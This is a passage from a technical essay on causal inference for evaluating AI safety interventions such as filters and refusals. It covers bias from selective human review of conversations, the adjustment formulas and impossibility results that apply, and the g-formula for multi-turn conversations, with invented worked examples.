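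The requirement about an intervention that influences review is needed because the two biases interact, as Correa and Bareinboim found. Suppose reviewers read half of all treated conversations and 1% of untreated ones, regardless of risk. If every conversation had a label, adjusting for risk would give the true effect. If the company had assigned the intervention by coin toss, comparing treated and untreated conversations in the reviewed set would also give the true effect. Neither approach works when targeting and selective review occur together. Because the system treats mostly risky requests and reviewers read more of the treated conversations, 29% of the reviewed set is high-risk, and adjusting for risk within that set gives an estimate of −6.6 points. The company can recover the true effect if it knows how common each risk level is in all traffic.

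**Unselected data on all of Z.** The formula is the selection-backdoor formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z)

Z must block all non-causal paths between X and Y, and X and Z must separate S from Y. The company has to record X, Y and Z for reviewed conversations, and Z for all traffic or a random sample of it. If Z contains several variables, the company has to record all of them for each of these conversations, because the weights are the frequencies of their combinations.

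**Unselected data on part of Z.** Write Zᵀ for the variables in Z that the company has for all traffic. The formula becomes

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S=1) P(z∖zᵀ | zᵀ, S=1) P(zᵀ)

where z∖zᵀ means the values of the remaining variables. Z and S together must block all non-causal paths between X and Y. In addition, Zᵀ alone must separate S from Y in the graph that remains after we delete the first arrow of every causal path from X to Y. The company has to record everything in Z for reviewed conversations but only Zᵀ for all traffic. The other two formulas are special cases of this one, in which Zᵀ is empty or is the whole of Z.

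Correa and colleagues motivate this version with a medical study. A genetic condition affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, and patients with severe headaches are more likely to enter the hospital's data. Data on headaches are widely available, but testing the whole population for the genetic condition would be very expensive. The formula requires this test only for the patients in the study.

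A user's intent is the company's equivalent of the genetic condition, since judging it for all traffic would take too much work. In the earlier example where the score missed part of users' intent, adjusting for the risk level alone gave a benefit of only 0.4 percentage points. Suppose review depends only on risk, and reviewers record the intent behind each request as well as the harm. Half of the reviewed high-risk requests have harmful intent, the same share as in all high-risk traffic. The harm rate for high-risk requests is then 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20 with the intervention and 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40 without it. Weighting by the risk levels in all traffic gives an estimated effect of −2.9 percentage points. So reviewers can supply a missing confounder as well as the label, provided they judge intent from the request alone. If they have already read the reply and its consequences,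 their judgement may depend on the intervention.

Using unselected data can make an adjustment invalid. Correa and colleagues describe a graph in which the analyst has to adjust for a variable using only its selected measurements, and weighting by the variable's frequencies in the whole population makes the formula invalid. The same is true of the score in the example with two account types. An analyst therefore has to use the graph to decide which variables to reweight.

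A graph can have exponentially many valid choices of Z and Zᵀ. Correa and colleagues give an algorithm that lists them, where the time between results grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. They also give a much faster algorithm that finds a single valid choice if any exists. A company could use the list before it sets up its logging to find the cheapest combination of measurements.

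### Recovering effects that adjustment misses

The example with detailed replies fails all three criteria, because the classifier's mark lies on the causal path from the instruction to harm. The effect is recoverable all the same. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, show that condition 2 is unnecessary if X and Z are both known for the whole population. Their result, written here for probabilities, is

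P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z⁺ P(z⁺) Σ_z⁻ P(z⁻ | x, z⁺) P(y | x, z⁺, z⁻, S=1)

The inner weights now depend on the treatment. In the example, the analyst weights detailed replies by 10% for conversations with the instruction and by 20% for those without, and gets the true harm rates of 3.4% and 5.8%. De Aguas, Pensar and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same kind of result in *Recovery and inference of causal effects with sequential adjustment for confounding*, for studies where participants drop out before the researchers measure the outcome.

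Most fields rarely have a record of the treatment for a whole population, but an AI company logs its own interventions, so it can use this relaxation with almost no extra effort. The relaxation also lets the company validly use scores computed after the reply. If such a score determines which conversations are reviewed, the analyst needs it to correct for review, and can use it safely by weighting it separately for treated and untreated traffic.

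More general algorithms search for a formula of any form that recovers the effect. *Identification of Causal Effect in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2018) proves that an earlier algorithm, RC, is complete when all the data come from the selected sample, so if RC fails, no other method can recover the effect without further assumptions.

When review depends on risk, reviewed conversations alone can never be enough to identify the effect. A second company could have traffic that is 85% high-risk and reviewers who choose conversations at random. Its reviewed conversations would have the same distribution as those in the example, but its true effect would be −17.1 points instead of −2.9. Distinguishing the two companies would require data on unreviewed traffic.

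The same paper introduces an algorithm, IDSB, for combining selected and unselected data. Correa and colleagues prove that it recovers every effect their adjustment criteria recover, and some others. In one of their graphs, no choice of adjustment variables works, but IDSB finds a formula that divides one weighted sum by another. They leave open whether IDSB finds every recoverable effect, so when a company has unselected data, an effect that IDSB fails to recover may still be recoverable. For a single score and a single intervention, adjustment or the formula of Hafer and Marx will usually be enough, and both are much easier to check by hand.

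### Estimation by weighting

With many adjustment variables, some combinations of values will have few reviewed conversations or none, and the analyst can't simply compute a harm rate for each. Inverse probability weighting avoids this by giving each reviewed conversation a weight that reflects how many conversations in all traffic it represents. Correa and colleagues multiply two weights:

- 1 / P(x | z, S=1), which corrects for targeting. A conversation counts for more if its treatment was unusual for its risk level.
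- P(S=1) / P(S=1 | zᵀ), which corrects for selective review. A conversation counts for more if reviewers rarely read others like it.

The estimated harm rate under X=x is the sum of these combined weights over the harmful reviewed conversations with that treatment, divided by the total number of reviewed conversations. Correa and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the data grow if the analyst's models for both probabilities are correct.

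In the example, reviewers read 5.9% of all conversations. A reviewed low-risk conversation that was treated gets a weight of 1/0.2 for treatment times 0.059/0.01 for review, or 29.5. A reviewed high-risk conversation that was treated gets 1/0.8 times 0.059/0.5, or about 0.15. On average, the reviewed and treated conversations include 800 harmful high-risk ones and 1.8 harmful low-risk ones. Their weights sum to about 171, and dividing by the 5,900 reviewed conversations gives the correct harm rate of 2.9%.

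The estimate is fragile because some labels carry very large weights. One harmful label in the treated low-risk group counts 200 times as much as one in the treated high-risk group and raises the estimated harm rate by half a percentage point. Reviewers read only 180 conversations in the treated low-risk group, and there is a 16% chance that they find no harm there. If the analyst takes both probabilities from the observed frequencies, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and 96% of its variance comes from the 900 reviewed low-risk conversations rather than the 5,000 high-risk ones.

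If reviewers read only 0.1% of low-risk conversations instead of 1%, the effect is still identified, but the standard error of the estimate rises to 2.6 points, nearly as large as the effect. Reviewers would read just 18 treated low-risk conversations and would probably find no harm in them. If they found none, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero for that group, and the analyst might report a confidence interval that is far too narrow. Capping the largest weights would make the estimate less variable, but it would also shift the mix of risk levels back towards that of the reviewed set.

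Weighting also depends on having the right review probabilities. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* tests this in simulations of a method that uses genetic variants to estimate the effects of risk factors on disease. Weighting reduced selection bias only when the probability of selection could be modelled accurately. When the bias was moderate, a wrong model could make the estimate worse than no correction. A company that samples conversations for review by a fixed rule can avoid this problem by logging the probability it used. If reviewers choose which conversations to review, the company has to model their choices.

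### Estimation by regression

With regression, the analyst models harm instead of review. To use Hafer and Marx's estimator, the analyst fits a regression of Y on X and Z to the reviewed conversations, then averages its predictions for each treatment over the distribution of Z in all traffic. If the intervention influences some of the variables in Z, the averaging step also requires a model of that influence.

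An older method, repeated regression, has the same first step but then predicts harm for every conversation in the traffic and regresses these predictions on X. This corrects for selective review but not for targeting. In the example, it would give harm rates of 6.8% with the intervention and 3.0% without it, the same misleading comparison the company would get if it labelled every conversation and made no adjustment.

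Hafer and Marx compared the two methods in simulations with both confounding and selection. In six set-ups, their estimator recovered the causal effect, while repeated regression recovered only the association between X and Y. They found the same pattern when they combined simulated treatments and outcomes with 25 background variables from a real trial of home visits for infants. They also tested the effect of missing a variable. A hidden factor that influenced only selection had little effect on the estimate, although it could increase the amount of data needed. One that influenced both selection and the outcome violated condition 3 and biased the estimate, but the estimate was still better than that from an ordinary regression on the selected data.

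These simulations used continuous treatments and outcomes, and the simplest version of the estimator would fail badly on the company's data. A linear regression with one coefficient for the intervention and one for the risk level constrains the effect on the harm rate to be the same number of points at both risk levels. In the reviewed set, the intervention's coefficient is −17.1 points. Averaging over all traffic cannot correct it, because changing the mix of risk levels shifts the predicted harm rates with and without the intervention by the same amount. The analyst has to let the effect vary with risk, for example by adding the product of X and Z to the regression. Averaging over all traffic then gives −2.9 points.

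When the regression model is correct, regression can be considerably more precise than weighting. Hafer and Marx report that repeated regression clearly outperformed a weighting estimator in the work that introduced the method. Regression is more precise partly because it uses data from the kinds of conversations that are often reviewed to predict harm in the kinds that rarely are, which becomes extrapolation where there are very few reviews. Hafer and Marx warn about such regions, and in one of their examples a version of the estimator that shrinks its coefficients towards zero was biased there.

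The two methods also fail differently when reviewers read no low-risk conversations. Weighting fails visibly, because no reviewed conversation can represent the low-risk traffic. A regression on a continuous risk score still produces an estimate by extending the trend among high-risk requests to scores that nobody reviewed. Its confidence interval may look reasonable, but the estimate for 90% of the traffic would come entirely from extrapolating the curve the analyst chose.

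## When review depends on the outcome

Selection-backdoor adjustment works when reviewers choose conversations based on risk and chance. But reviewers often open a conversation because something harmful seems to have happened in it. Harm (Y) then influences review (S), so the causal graph gains the arrow Y → S. Condition 3 of the criterion fails because adjusting for risk cannot block a direct arrow from Y to S.

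Hafer and Marx's formula still recovers the effect if harm influences review only through flags or scores that the company logs for all traffic. It fails if reviewers read only flagged conversations, or if they find others through unrecorded complaints and hunches. Most review queues probably have at least one of these problems.

### The impossibility theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2014 that P(y | x) is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if S is independent of Y given X. Under that independence, P(y | x) equals P(y | x, S=1), which the analyst can compute from the reviewed conversations. Without it, no formula recovers P(y | x) unless the analyst adds assumptions or data. The backdoor criterion is less strict in this sense, because another formula may still identify an effect when the criterion fails.

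The proof constructs pairs of models that produce the same reviewed data but have different harm rates. The simplest pair uses the graph X → Y → S:

- **Selective review.** The intervention is on in half of all conversations. Half of all conversations are harmful, with or without it. Reviewers read a share α of the harmful conversations and a different share β of the harmless ones.
- **Random review.** The intervention is again on in half of all conversations. A share α/(α+β) of conversations is harmful, with or without it, and reviewers choose conversations at random.

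Harmful conversations make up α/(α+β) of what reviewers read at both companies, the one with selective review and the one with random review. If α is 50% and β is 1%, that share is 98%, but the true harm rate is 50% at the company with selective review and 98% at the company with random review.

Bareinboim and colleagues extend the construction to every graph in which the independence fails. If harm leads to review through several steps, such as a complaint that goes to a support team and then to a triage queue, each added step in their example shrinks the discrepancy roughly fivefold but never removes it.

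The intervention does nothing in either of these two models, so the pair shows only that the harm rates can't be recovered. A similar pair shows that the effect can't be recovered either. In the running example, the intervention cuts the harm rate for high-risk requests from 40% to 20%. If reviewers read 50% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, the harm rates among those reviewed are 97.1% without the intervention and 92.6% with it. Another company could have 97.1% and 92.6% as its true harm rates and review conversations at random. The two companies' reviewed logs could be identical, but the effect is −20 percentage points at the first company and −4.5 at the second.

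*Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues, 2016) gives the general condition, proved by Bareinboim and Tian in 2015, for identifying P(y | do(x)) from selected data alone. This is possible if and only if no variable that influences Y by a route avoiding X also influences S. Y counts as one of its own influences here, so any path of arrows from harm (Y) to review (S) violates the condition.

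### How wrong the formula can be

A company that overlooks the arrow Y → S may still apply the selection-backdoor formula. The table shows the results under two review rules, again with 100,000 conversations and the true risk levels as weights. Under harm-driven review, reviewers read 50% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Under intervention-sensitive review, they read 90% of harmful conversations that had the intervention, 20% of harmful ones that didn't, and 2% of harmless ones.

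| | True value | Harm-driven review | Intervention-sensitive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk harm rate, with intervention | 20% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| High-risk harm rate, without | 40% | 97.1% | 87.0% |
| Low-risk harm rate, with intervention | 1% | 33.6% | 31.3% |
| Low-risk harm rate, without | 2% | 50.5% | 16.9% |
| Weighted harm rate, with intervention | 2.9% | 39.5% | 37.3% |
| Weighted harm rate, without | 5.8% | 55.2% | 23.9% |
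| Estimated effect (points) | −2.9 | −15.7 | +13.4 |

Harm-driven review exaggerates the benefit more than fivefold. Most of the error comes from low-risk traffic, where a true gap of 1 point appears as 17 points. At high risk, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 4.5 because both reviewed rates are close to 100%.

Intervention-sensitive review reverses the sign of the estimated effect. This could happen if the system opens a ticket whenever a filter fires, so that somebody checks how the conversation ended, while the company learns of harm in unfiltered conversations only through complaints. The company would then find much more harm with the filter on than with it off, and might switch off a filter that halves harm.

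Real moderation can select harmful content even more strongly than these invented rules do. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, annotated posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. They judged that 83.7% of the posts labelled by Bluesky's moderation service were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. The odds of harm are therefore about 185 times as high among labelled posts, whereas harm-driven review in the example multiplies them by 50. The comparison is rough because a moderation label is a decision about a post rather than a review of a conversation, and because the researchers balanced their labelled sample across nine categories instead of keeping the natural mix.

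### What the odds ratio preserves

The odds of harm are the number of harmful conversations divided by the number of harmless ones. The odds ratio is the odds with the intervention divided by the odds without it. At high risk the true odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 with the intervention and 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 without, so the odds ratio is 0.375.

Suppose that within a risk level, reviewers read a fraction a of harmful conversations and a fraction b of harmless ones, whether or not the intervention was on. Review then multiplies the odds of harm with and without the intervention by the same factor, a/b, which cancels in their ratio. In the example, reviewers read 800 harmful and 64 harmless high-risk conversations with the intervention, and 400 harmful and 12 harmless ones without it. The odds of harm in these reviewed conversations are 12.5 with the intervention and 33.3 without it, and their ratio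 is again 0.375. At low risk, the true and reviewed odds ratios are both 0.495.

Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which recruit people with and without a disease and compare their past exposures. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, explain that these studies report odds ratios because odds ratios, and functions of them, are the only measures of association that do not depend on how common the exposure and the outcome are. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the odds ratio from selected data. Dufournet and colleagues state the condition for an odds ratio within levels of Z: either X must be independent of S given Y and Z, or Y must be independent of S given X and Z. Harm-driven review satisfies the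 first alternative. The odds ratio is also causal if Z removes the confounding, as it does here.

An odds ratio gives the direction of the effect and allows a valid test of whether there is any effect, but it does not show how much harm the intervention prevented. An odds ratio of 0.375 fits a fall in the harm rate from 40% to 20%, but also one from 1% to 0.4%. Where harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two harm rates, so a company that finds 0.495 at low risk can say that the intervention roughly halves harm there. At high risk the intervention also halves harm, but the odds ratio is 0.375, so reading it as a ratio of harm rates would overstate the effect.

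To turn the odds ratio into percentage points, the company needs to know how common harm is. Bareinboim and colleagues show that P(y | x) becomes recoverable if X is independent of S given Y and the prevalence of Y is known. The analyst works backwards by Bayes' rule. At high risk, two thirds of reviewed harmful conversations had the intervention, as did 84.2% of reviewed harmless ones. Harm-driven review leaves these shares undistorted. If the company learns from some other source that 24% of all high-risk conversations are harmful, the harm rate with the intervention is

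0.24 × 0.667 / (0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.842) = 0.20

A small random sample could supply the 24%. The large reviewed set still helps, because *Multi-Source Causal Inference Using Control Variates* (2021) shows how odds ratios from outcome-selected data can make an estimate from other data more precise.

### When the intervention changes who gets reviewed

Intervention-sensitive review also distorts the odds ratio. Reviewers are 90/2 = 45 times as likely to review a harmful conversation as a harmless one when the intervention was on, but only 20/2 = 10 times as likely when it was off. These factors no longer cancel, so review multiplies the odds ratio by 45/10 = 4.5. The odds ratio becomes 1.69 at high risk and 2.23 at low risk, so the intervention seems to cause harm at both levels.

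The exact requirement is slightly weaker than the intervention having no effect on review. *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2022) assumes only that the treatment does not change the ratio between the selection rates of cases with and without the outcome. For example, if reviewers read filtered conversations half as often as others, the odds ratio would be unchanged as long as the reduction was the same for harmful and harmless conversations. A causal graph can't represent such a numerical coincidence, so the company would have to argue for it from its review procedures.

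Dufournet and colleagues describe how the requirement fails in road safety research. Researchers estimate the effect of alcohol by comparing drivers responsible for a crash with drivers involved but not responsible. Their records mostly cover severe crashes. Alcohol leads people to drive faster, and speed makes crashes more severe, so alcohol affects which crashes enter the data even among drivers who made the same kind of error. Adjusting for age, time of day and similar confounders does not restore the odds ratio. A safety intervention can likewise affect which conversations are reviewed. A visible warning may prompt users to complain about a conversation, and a refusal may make a harmful exchange look too unremarkable to escalate.

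Sometimes the company can at least work out the direction of the bias. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) proves that if exposure and outcome both push selection in the same direction, and their joint effect on it is no more than their separate effects would imply, the odds ratio in the selected data is no larger than the true one. Suppose reviewers read 10% of harmless conversations when the filter fires and 1% when it doesn't, and 60% and 50% of harmful ones. They are then 6 times as likely to read a harmful conversation as a harmless one when the filter fires, and 50 times as likely when it doesn't. The high-risk odds ratio falls from 0.375 to 0.045, making the filter look far more protective than it is. Under intervention-sensitive review, the joint effect is larger than the separate effects would imply, so the theorem doesn't apply and the bias is in the opposite direction.

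### Bounds from traffic totals

The company also knows how many conversations, reviewed or not, had each combination of risk level and intervention. These totals alone help very little, because under harm-driven review, reviewers read only about 3,000 of the 100,000 conversations. Anywhere from none to all of the other 97,000 could be harmful.

To find the worst-case bounds, we fill in the missing labels in the most extreme ways. Of the 8,000 high-risk conversations with the intervention, reviewers confirmed harm in 800 and its absence in 64, so the harm rate lies between 10% and 99.2%. Doing the same for the other groups and weighting by risk level gives these ranges:

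- with the intervention, 1.5% to 99.0%
- without it, 2.9% to 99.1%

The effect could therefore be anywhere from −97.6 to +96.1 percentage points, a range almost as wide as it would be with no data.

Since reviewers look for harm, a weak but reasonable assumption is that unreviewed conversations are no more harmful than reviewed ones with the same risk level and treatment. Under this assumption, the range shrinks to between −53.7 and +36.6 points, so the effect could still be positive or negative.

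Some unreviewed conversations are harmful, but a common shortcut counts them all as harmless by dividing confirmed harm by all traffic. Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts most similar to labelled ones and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, estimate that the service catches only 22% of harmful posts. That estimate is uncertain because a random sample of 1,000 posts contains only about 27 harmful ones.

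The company can still learn about the intervention's effect by counting confirmed harm if reviewers catch the same share of harm with and without the intervention and at both risk levels. It doesn't matter how many harmless conversations they read. In the example with harm-driven review, reviewers find half of all harm. After adjusting for risk, confirmed harm occurs in 1.45% of conversations with the intervention and 2.9% without it. Both rates are half the true ones, so their ratio is correct. Dividing the estimated effect of −1.45 points by one half, the share of harm reviewers catch, gives the true effect of −2.9 points.

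With intervention-sensitive review, the rate of confirmed harm is 2.61% with the intervention on and 1.16% with it off, so the intervention appears to more than double harm. From these rates, the analyst can calculate that it actually reduces harm if reviewers catch more than 2.25 times as large a share of harm with the intervention on as with it off. In the example, they catch 4.5 times as large a share. A company that knows its filter opens tickets could hardly rule out a ratio above 2.25. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) develops sensitivity analysis for the broader problem of outcomes missing for some cases.

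### A fragile way to recover the effect

The impossibility theorem concerns reviewed data alone. If review depends only on harm and risk, adding the traffic totals is enough to recover the effect, even when nobody knows the review rates. Let each reviewed harmful high-risk conversation represent A conversations in the traffic, and each reviewed harmless one represent B. The totals with and without the intervention then give two equations:

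- 800A + 64B = 8,000
- 400A + 12B = 2,000

The solution is A = 2 and B = 100, the inverses of the true review rates of 50% and 1%. The low-risk totals give the same values, and the resulting effect is −2.9 points. If the odds ratio at some risk level were 1, the equations would have no unique solution, but the effect at that level would be zero.

When harm is rare, a small error in the assumption makes the estimate badly wrong. Suppose reviewers read 1.1% of harmless conversations with the intervention and 1.0% of those without, and everything else stays the same. The estimate changes from −2.9 to −10.6 points, which still looks plausible, so the analyst may not notice the error. If reviewers instead read 0.9% of harmless conversations with the intervention, the low-risk equations imply a negative number of harmful conversations. The analyst can tell from this impossible result that the assumption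 is wrong. The equations also give an impossible result under intervention-sensitive review.

Chance produces errors of the same size. Reviewers read about 178 harmless low-risk conversations with the intervention, and that count would typically vary by 7% or 8% between samples. The method might be useful when harms are common and review samples are very large. For rare harms, I expect the ratio of confirmed harm to be more trustworthy, since it doesn't use the reviews of harmless conversations that cause these errors.

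### Restricting the shape of the distributions

Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* that an average effect can be identified even when the outcome drives selection, if the analyst restricts the distributions involved. Their general theorem applies the usual definition of identification to the restricted set of models, so the practical question is which restrictions are enough.

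Their result for selection by chance makes four assumptions:

1. The measured covariates remove all confounding.
2. Every kind of case has a probability of treatment between c and 1 − c, for some c above zero.
3. Every case has a probability of selection above some fixed d greater than zero.
4. The outcome is continuous and, given the covariates, follows a distribution from a named family: Gaussian, Laplace, Pareto or log-normal.

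The company might meet the first three conditions if it partly randomized both the filter and the review for every kind of conversation. The fourth, which the proof requires, cannot hold for a yes/no harm label.

If two Gaussian distributions have the same spread but different averages, the ratio of their densities goes to infinity or zero as the outcome grows. Selection probabilities between d and 1 and treatment probabilities between c and 1 − c can change that ratio only by a limited factor, so the selected data from the two models must differ somewhere in the tail. A harm label has only two values, so there is no tail in which the ratio grows without limit or goes to zero. If the harm rate is 20% in one model and 92.6% in another, the ratio of their probabilities is 0.22 for harm and 10.8 for no harm. A suitable review rule can cancel both ratios, as happened in the pair of companies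 with identical high-risk logs.

Qiu and colleagues also cover selection by a fixed rule that excludes every case in some region and includes all others. Here they assume the logarithm of the density is a polynomial. Two polynomials that differ by a constant over an interval differ by that constant everywhere, so the visible part of the distribution determines the hidden part. The argument again fails for a yes/no label, because if reviewers see only harmful conversations, every label is 1 regardless of the harm rate.

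Replacing the label with a severity score would not necessarily help. A scale from 0 to 100 has no unlimited tail, and densities on it usually have a bounded ratio. Financial loss from fraud might follow a log-normal distribution among conversations that caused any loss, but most conversations cause none, and the cluster at exactly zero has no density.

For Laplace distributions, one of the four families, the proof also assumes that the two candidates differ in spread, but the statement of the result omits this restriction. It is needed because two Laplace distributions with equal spread and different averages have a bounded density ratio, so selection can make them look identical if d is small enough.

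The experiments are a reason for caution even where the assumptions hold. Qiu and colleagues took diabetes status and body mass index for 10,000 people from All of Us, a large US health database, and generated an artificial outcome with Gaussian noise so that the true effect was known and the conditions held. About 2,500 people remained after selection. The estimators removed much but not all of the bias, and Qiu and colleagues attribute the remainder to the complexity of real data, including treatment probabilities as low as about 0.05. A safety team using this method for a continuous measure of harm would be relying on an assumption about the shape of a tail it had barely observed, and it could not fully check that assumption with the selected data.

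### Users who leave

Selection can also happen before anyone decides what to review. If a company wants to know how an intervention affects harm over the following month, it can observe only the users who stay. Those who leave after a refusal or an account warning have no later conversations to label. Here S indicates whether a user stayed, and both the intervention and the user's intentions may influence it.

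In June 2020 the social network Reddit banned around 2,000 communities for toxicity and hate speech. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, tracked the comments that 16,540 regular members of 15 of these communities made elsewhere on Reddit. In the seven months after the ban, 15.6% of these members posted nothing, compared with about 2% of a comparison group. Before the ban, the members who left had an average toxicity score of 0.167, against 0.147 for those who stayed. Among those who stayed, toxicity fell by 4.1%.

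The researchers compared the same people before and after the ban, so the departures did not cause the 4.1% fall. A cruder comparison between everyone before the ban and the remaining users after it would show a fall of about 6%, a third of which comes from losing the more toxic members. But the 4.1% covers only people who stayed, so it doesn't measure how the others behaved after leaving. Cima and colleagues presume that many of them moved to other platforms.

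When users leave, a company can misjudge its intervention even if it assigns the intervention by coin toss and labels every remaining user correctly. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 users have harmful intent, and 40% of those cause harm within a month, as do 2% of the other 900. The overall rate is 5.8%. Suppose a filter makes half of the users with harmful intent leave and changes nobody else's behaviour. The rate among the remaining 950 is 4.0%, so the filter seems to have made users safer. If half of the ordinary users leave in frustration instead, the rate among the remaining 550 rises to 8.9%, although the number who cause harm falls from 58 to 49.

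The right method depends on which harm the company wants to measure. If it wants to measure harm on its own service, users who have left cause none, so it can count them as zeros and divide by everyone originally assigned to each group. In the example where harmful users leave, this gives 3.8% with the filter and 5.8% without. If it wants to measure harm anywhere, it is missing the outcomes of users who left, and they are likely to be the people who matter most. Reviewing a random sample of conversations would not supply those outcomes, because these users' later conversations take place on someone else's system.

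## Feedback followed turn by turn

So far each conversation has been a single request and reply. In a longer one, the intervention influences the risk of the next request, and that risk influences the next intervention, so a graph with one node per variable would contain a cycle. The backdoor criterion relies on d-separation, which requires a graph without cycles. Time-stamped logs allow a separate node for each variable at each turn, which removes the cycle because later turns cannot influence earlier ones.

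### The unrolled graph

An unrolled graph has a separate node for each variable in each turn. X1 is the intervention in the first turn, and Z2, X2 and Y2 are the risk level, intervention and harm label in the second. Suppose the system assigns X1 by coin toss and targets X2 by risk as before. The arrows are then

- X1 → Z2, because a warning or refusal changes what the user asks next;
- Z2 → X2, because the system intervenes more often on risky requests;
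- Z2 → Y2 and X2 → Y2, as in the single-turn example;
- U → Z2 and U → Y2, because the user's hidden intent, U, affects both the next request and the harm.

Every arrow points forward in time, so the graph has no cycles and d-separation applies. A longer conversation only adds more copies of the same nodes.

Medical researchers have studied this structure for decades. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV care. Before 2016, doctors started antiretroviral therapy once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. The therapy raised the count, doctors used the count to guide later treatment, and both the therapy and the count affected the patient's health.

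The company now wants to compare policies for a whole conversation. The simplest comparison is between P(Y2 | do(X1=1, X2=1)), with the intervention on in both turns, and P(Y2 | do(X1=0, X2=0)), with it off in both.

### Why ordinary adjustment fails

Suppose 30% of users make a high-risk second request if the system did not intervene in the first turn, and 60% do if it did, perhaps because a refusal annoys them or leads them to rephrase the request more aggressively. In the second turn, the system again intervenes on 80% of high-risk requests and 20% of low-risk ones. As in the original example, the harm rate for high-risk requests is 40% without the intervention and 20% with it, and the rate for low-risk requests is 2% without it and 1% with it.

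The analyst has to adjust for Z2 because it confounds X2. Among conversations that had the intervention in both turns, 86% of second requests are high-risk and the harm rate is 17.3%. Among those that had it in neither turn, 10% are high-risk and the harm rate is 5.7%. In the raw comparison, the intervention therefore appears to raise the harm rate by 11.6 percentage points.

Backdoor adjustment applied to the second turn alone correctly estimates how much second-turn harm the second-turn intervention prevents if the first turn stays as it was. Across all traffic 45% of second requests are high-risk, so the estimated effect is 0.45 × (−0.20) + 0.55 × (−0.01), or −9.6 points. This is not the effect of the whole policy, because the adjustment holds the risk of the second request fixed and so omits the harm that the first intervention causes by changing that request. An always-on policy would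 make 60% of second requests high-risk and an always-off policy 30%, so neither would produce the 45% used in the estimate.

Holding Z2 fixed also creates a false association, because Z2 is a collider between X1 and U. Suppose neither intervention affects harm. 30% of users have harmful intent, always make a high-risk second request, and cause harm 40% of the time. The other users never cause harm, and three in seven of them make a high-risk second request after a first intervention, but none do without one. The share of users who make a high-risk request is again 30% without a first intervention and 60% with one. Without the intervention, everyone who makes a high-risk request has harmful intent, so the harm rate among them is 40%. With it, only half of them have harmful intent, so the rate is 20%. The intervention seems to halve harm among high-risk requests, although the overall rate is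 12% either way.

Leaving Z2 out is therefore wrong, and so is adjusting for it in the usual way. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this problem intermediate confounding.

### The g-formula

James Robins, a physician who turned to statistics after being asked in court whether workplace chemicals had caused a worker's illness, solved this problem in 1986. His g-formula for two turns is

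P(y2 | do(x1, x2)) = Σ_z2 P(y2 | x1, x2, z2) P(z2 | x1)

Like backdoor adjustment, it compares harm rates within levels of Z2, but it weights each level by how common that level is after the first intervention in question. The derivation has four steps.

1. P(y2 | do(x1, x2)) = P(y2 | x1, do(x2)). The system assigned X1 by coin toss, so users who received x1 are representative of all users.
2. = Σ_z2 P(y2 | x1, do(x2), z2) P(z2 | x1, do(x2)). This splits the harm rate by the risk of the second request.
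3. = Σ_z2 P(y2 | x1, do(x2), z2) P(z2 | x1). The user made the second request before the system chose X2, so setting X2 cannot change it.
4. = Σ_z2 P(y2 | x1, x2, z2) P(z2 | x1). Among users with the same first intervention and the same second risk level, only chance determines X2, so observing it is as good as setting it.

The analyst replaces do(x1) with x1 before splitting by Z2, and so never has to compare users who had different first interventions but the same level of Z2. Hidden intent would distort that comparison.

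In the example, the second-turn harm rates are

- always on, 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.124
- always off, 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.134

The policy prevents 1.0 percentage point of harm, about a tenth of the per-turn estimate. If more than about 65% of users returned with high-risk requests after an intervention, the always-on policy would increase second-turn harm, even though the intervention halves harm in every turn where the system applies it. In the example where neither intervention has an effect, the g-formula gives 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

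These figures leave out the first turn, where the intervention reduces harm directly. If first requests have the original mix of risk, the harm rate in the first turn is 2.9% with the intervention and 5.8% without it. Adding the two turns gives the following totals.

| Policy | High-risk second requests | Second-turn harm rate | Harmful turns per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 30% | 13.4% | 19.2 |
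| Always on | 60% | 12.4% | 15.3 |
| On, then off | 60% | 24.8% | 27.7 |
| Off, then on | 30% | 6.7% | 12.5 |
| Off, then on only for high-risk requests | 30% | 7.4% | 13.2 |

Over both turns, keeping the intervention always on gives 3.9 fewer harmful turns per 100 conversations than keeping it always off. It would lose that advantage only if it led about 80% of users to come back with risky requests. But with these invented figures, the company would do better still by intervening only on the second turn. A per-turn analysis would miss this because it finds a benefit in each turn separately.

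The last policy in the table chooses X2 based on Z2, as a real filter would. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, explain that the "g" stands for generalized treatment regimes, which include such rules. The analyst replaces the fixed x2 in the formula with the value the rule gives for each z2. When hidden variables require a different formula, *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) shows how to evaluate these rules with existing algorithms for fixed interventions.

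### The sequential backdoor condition

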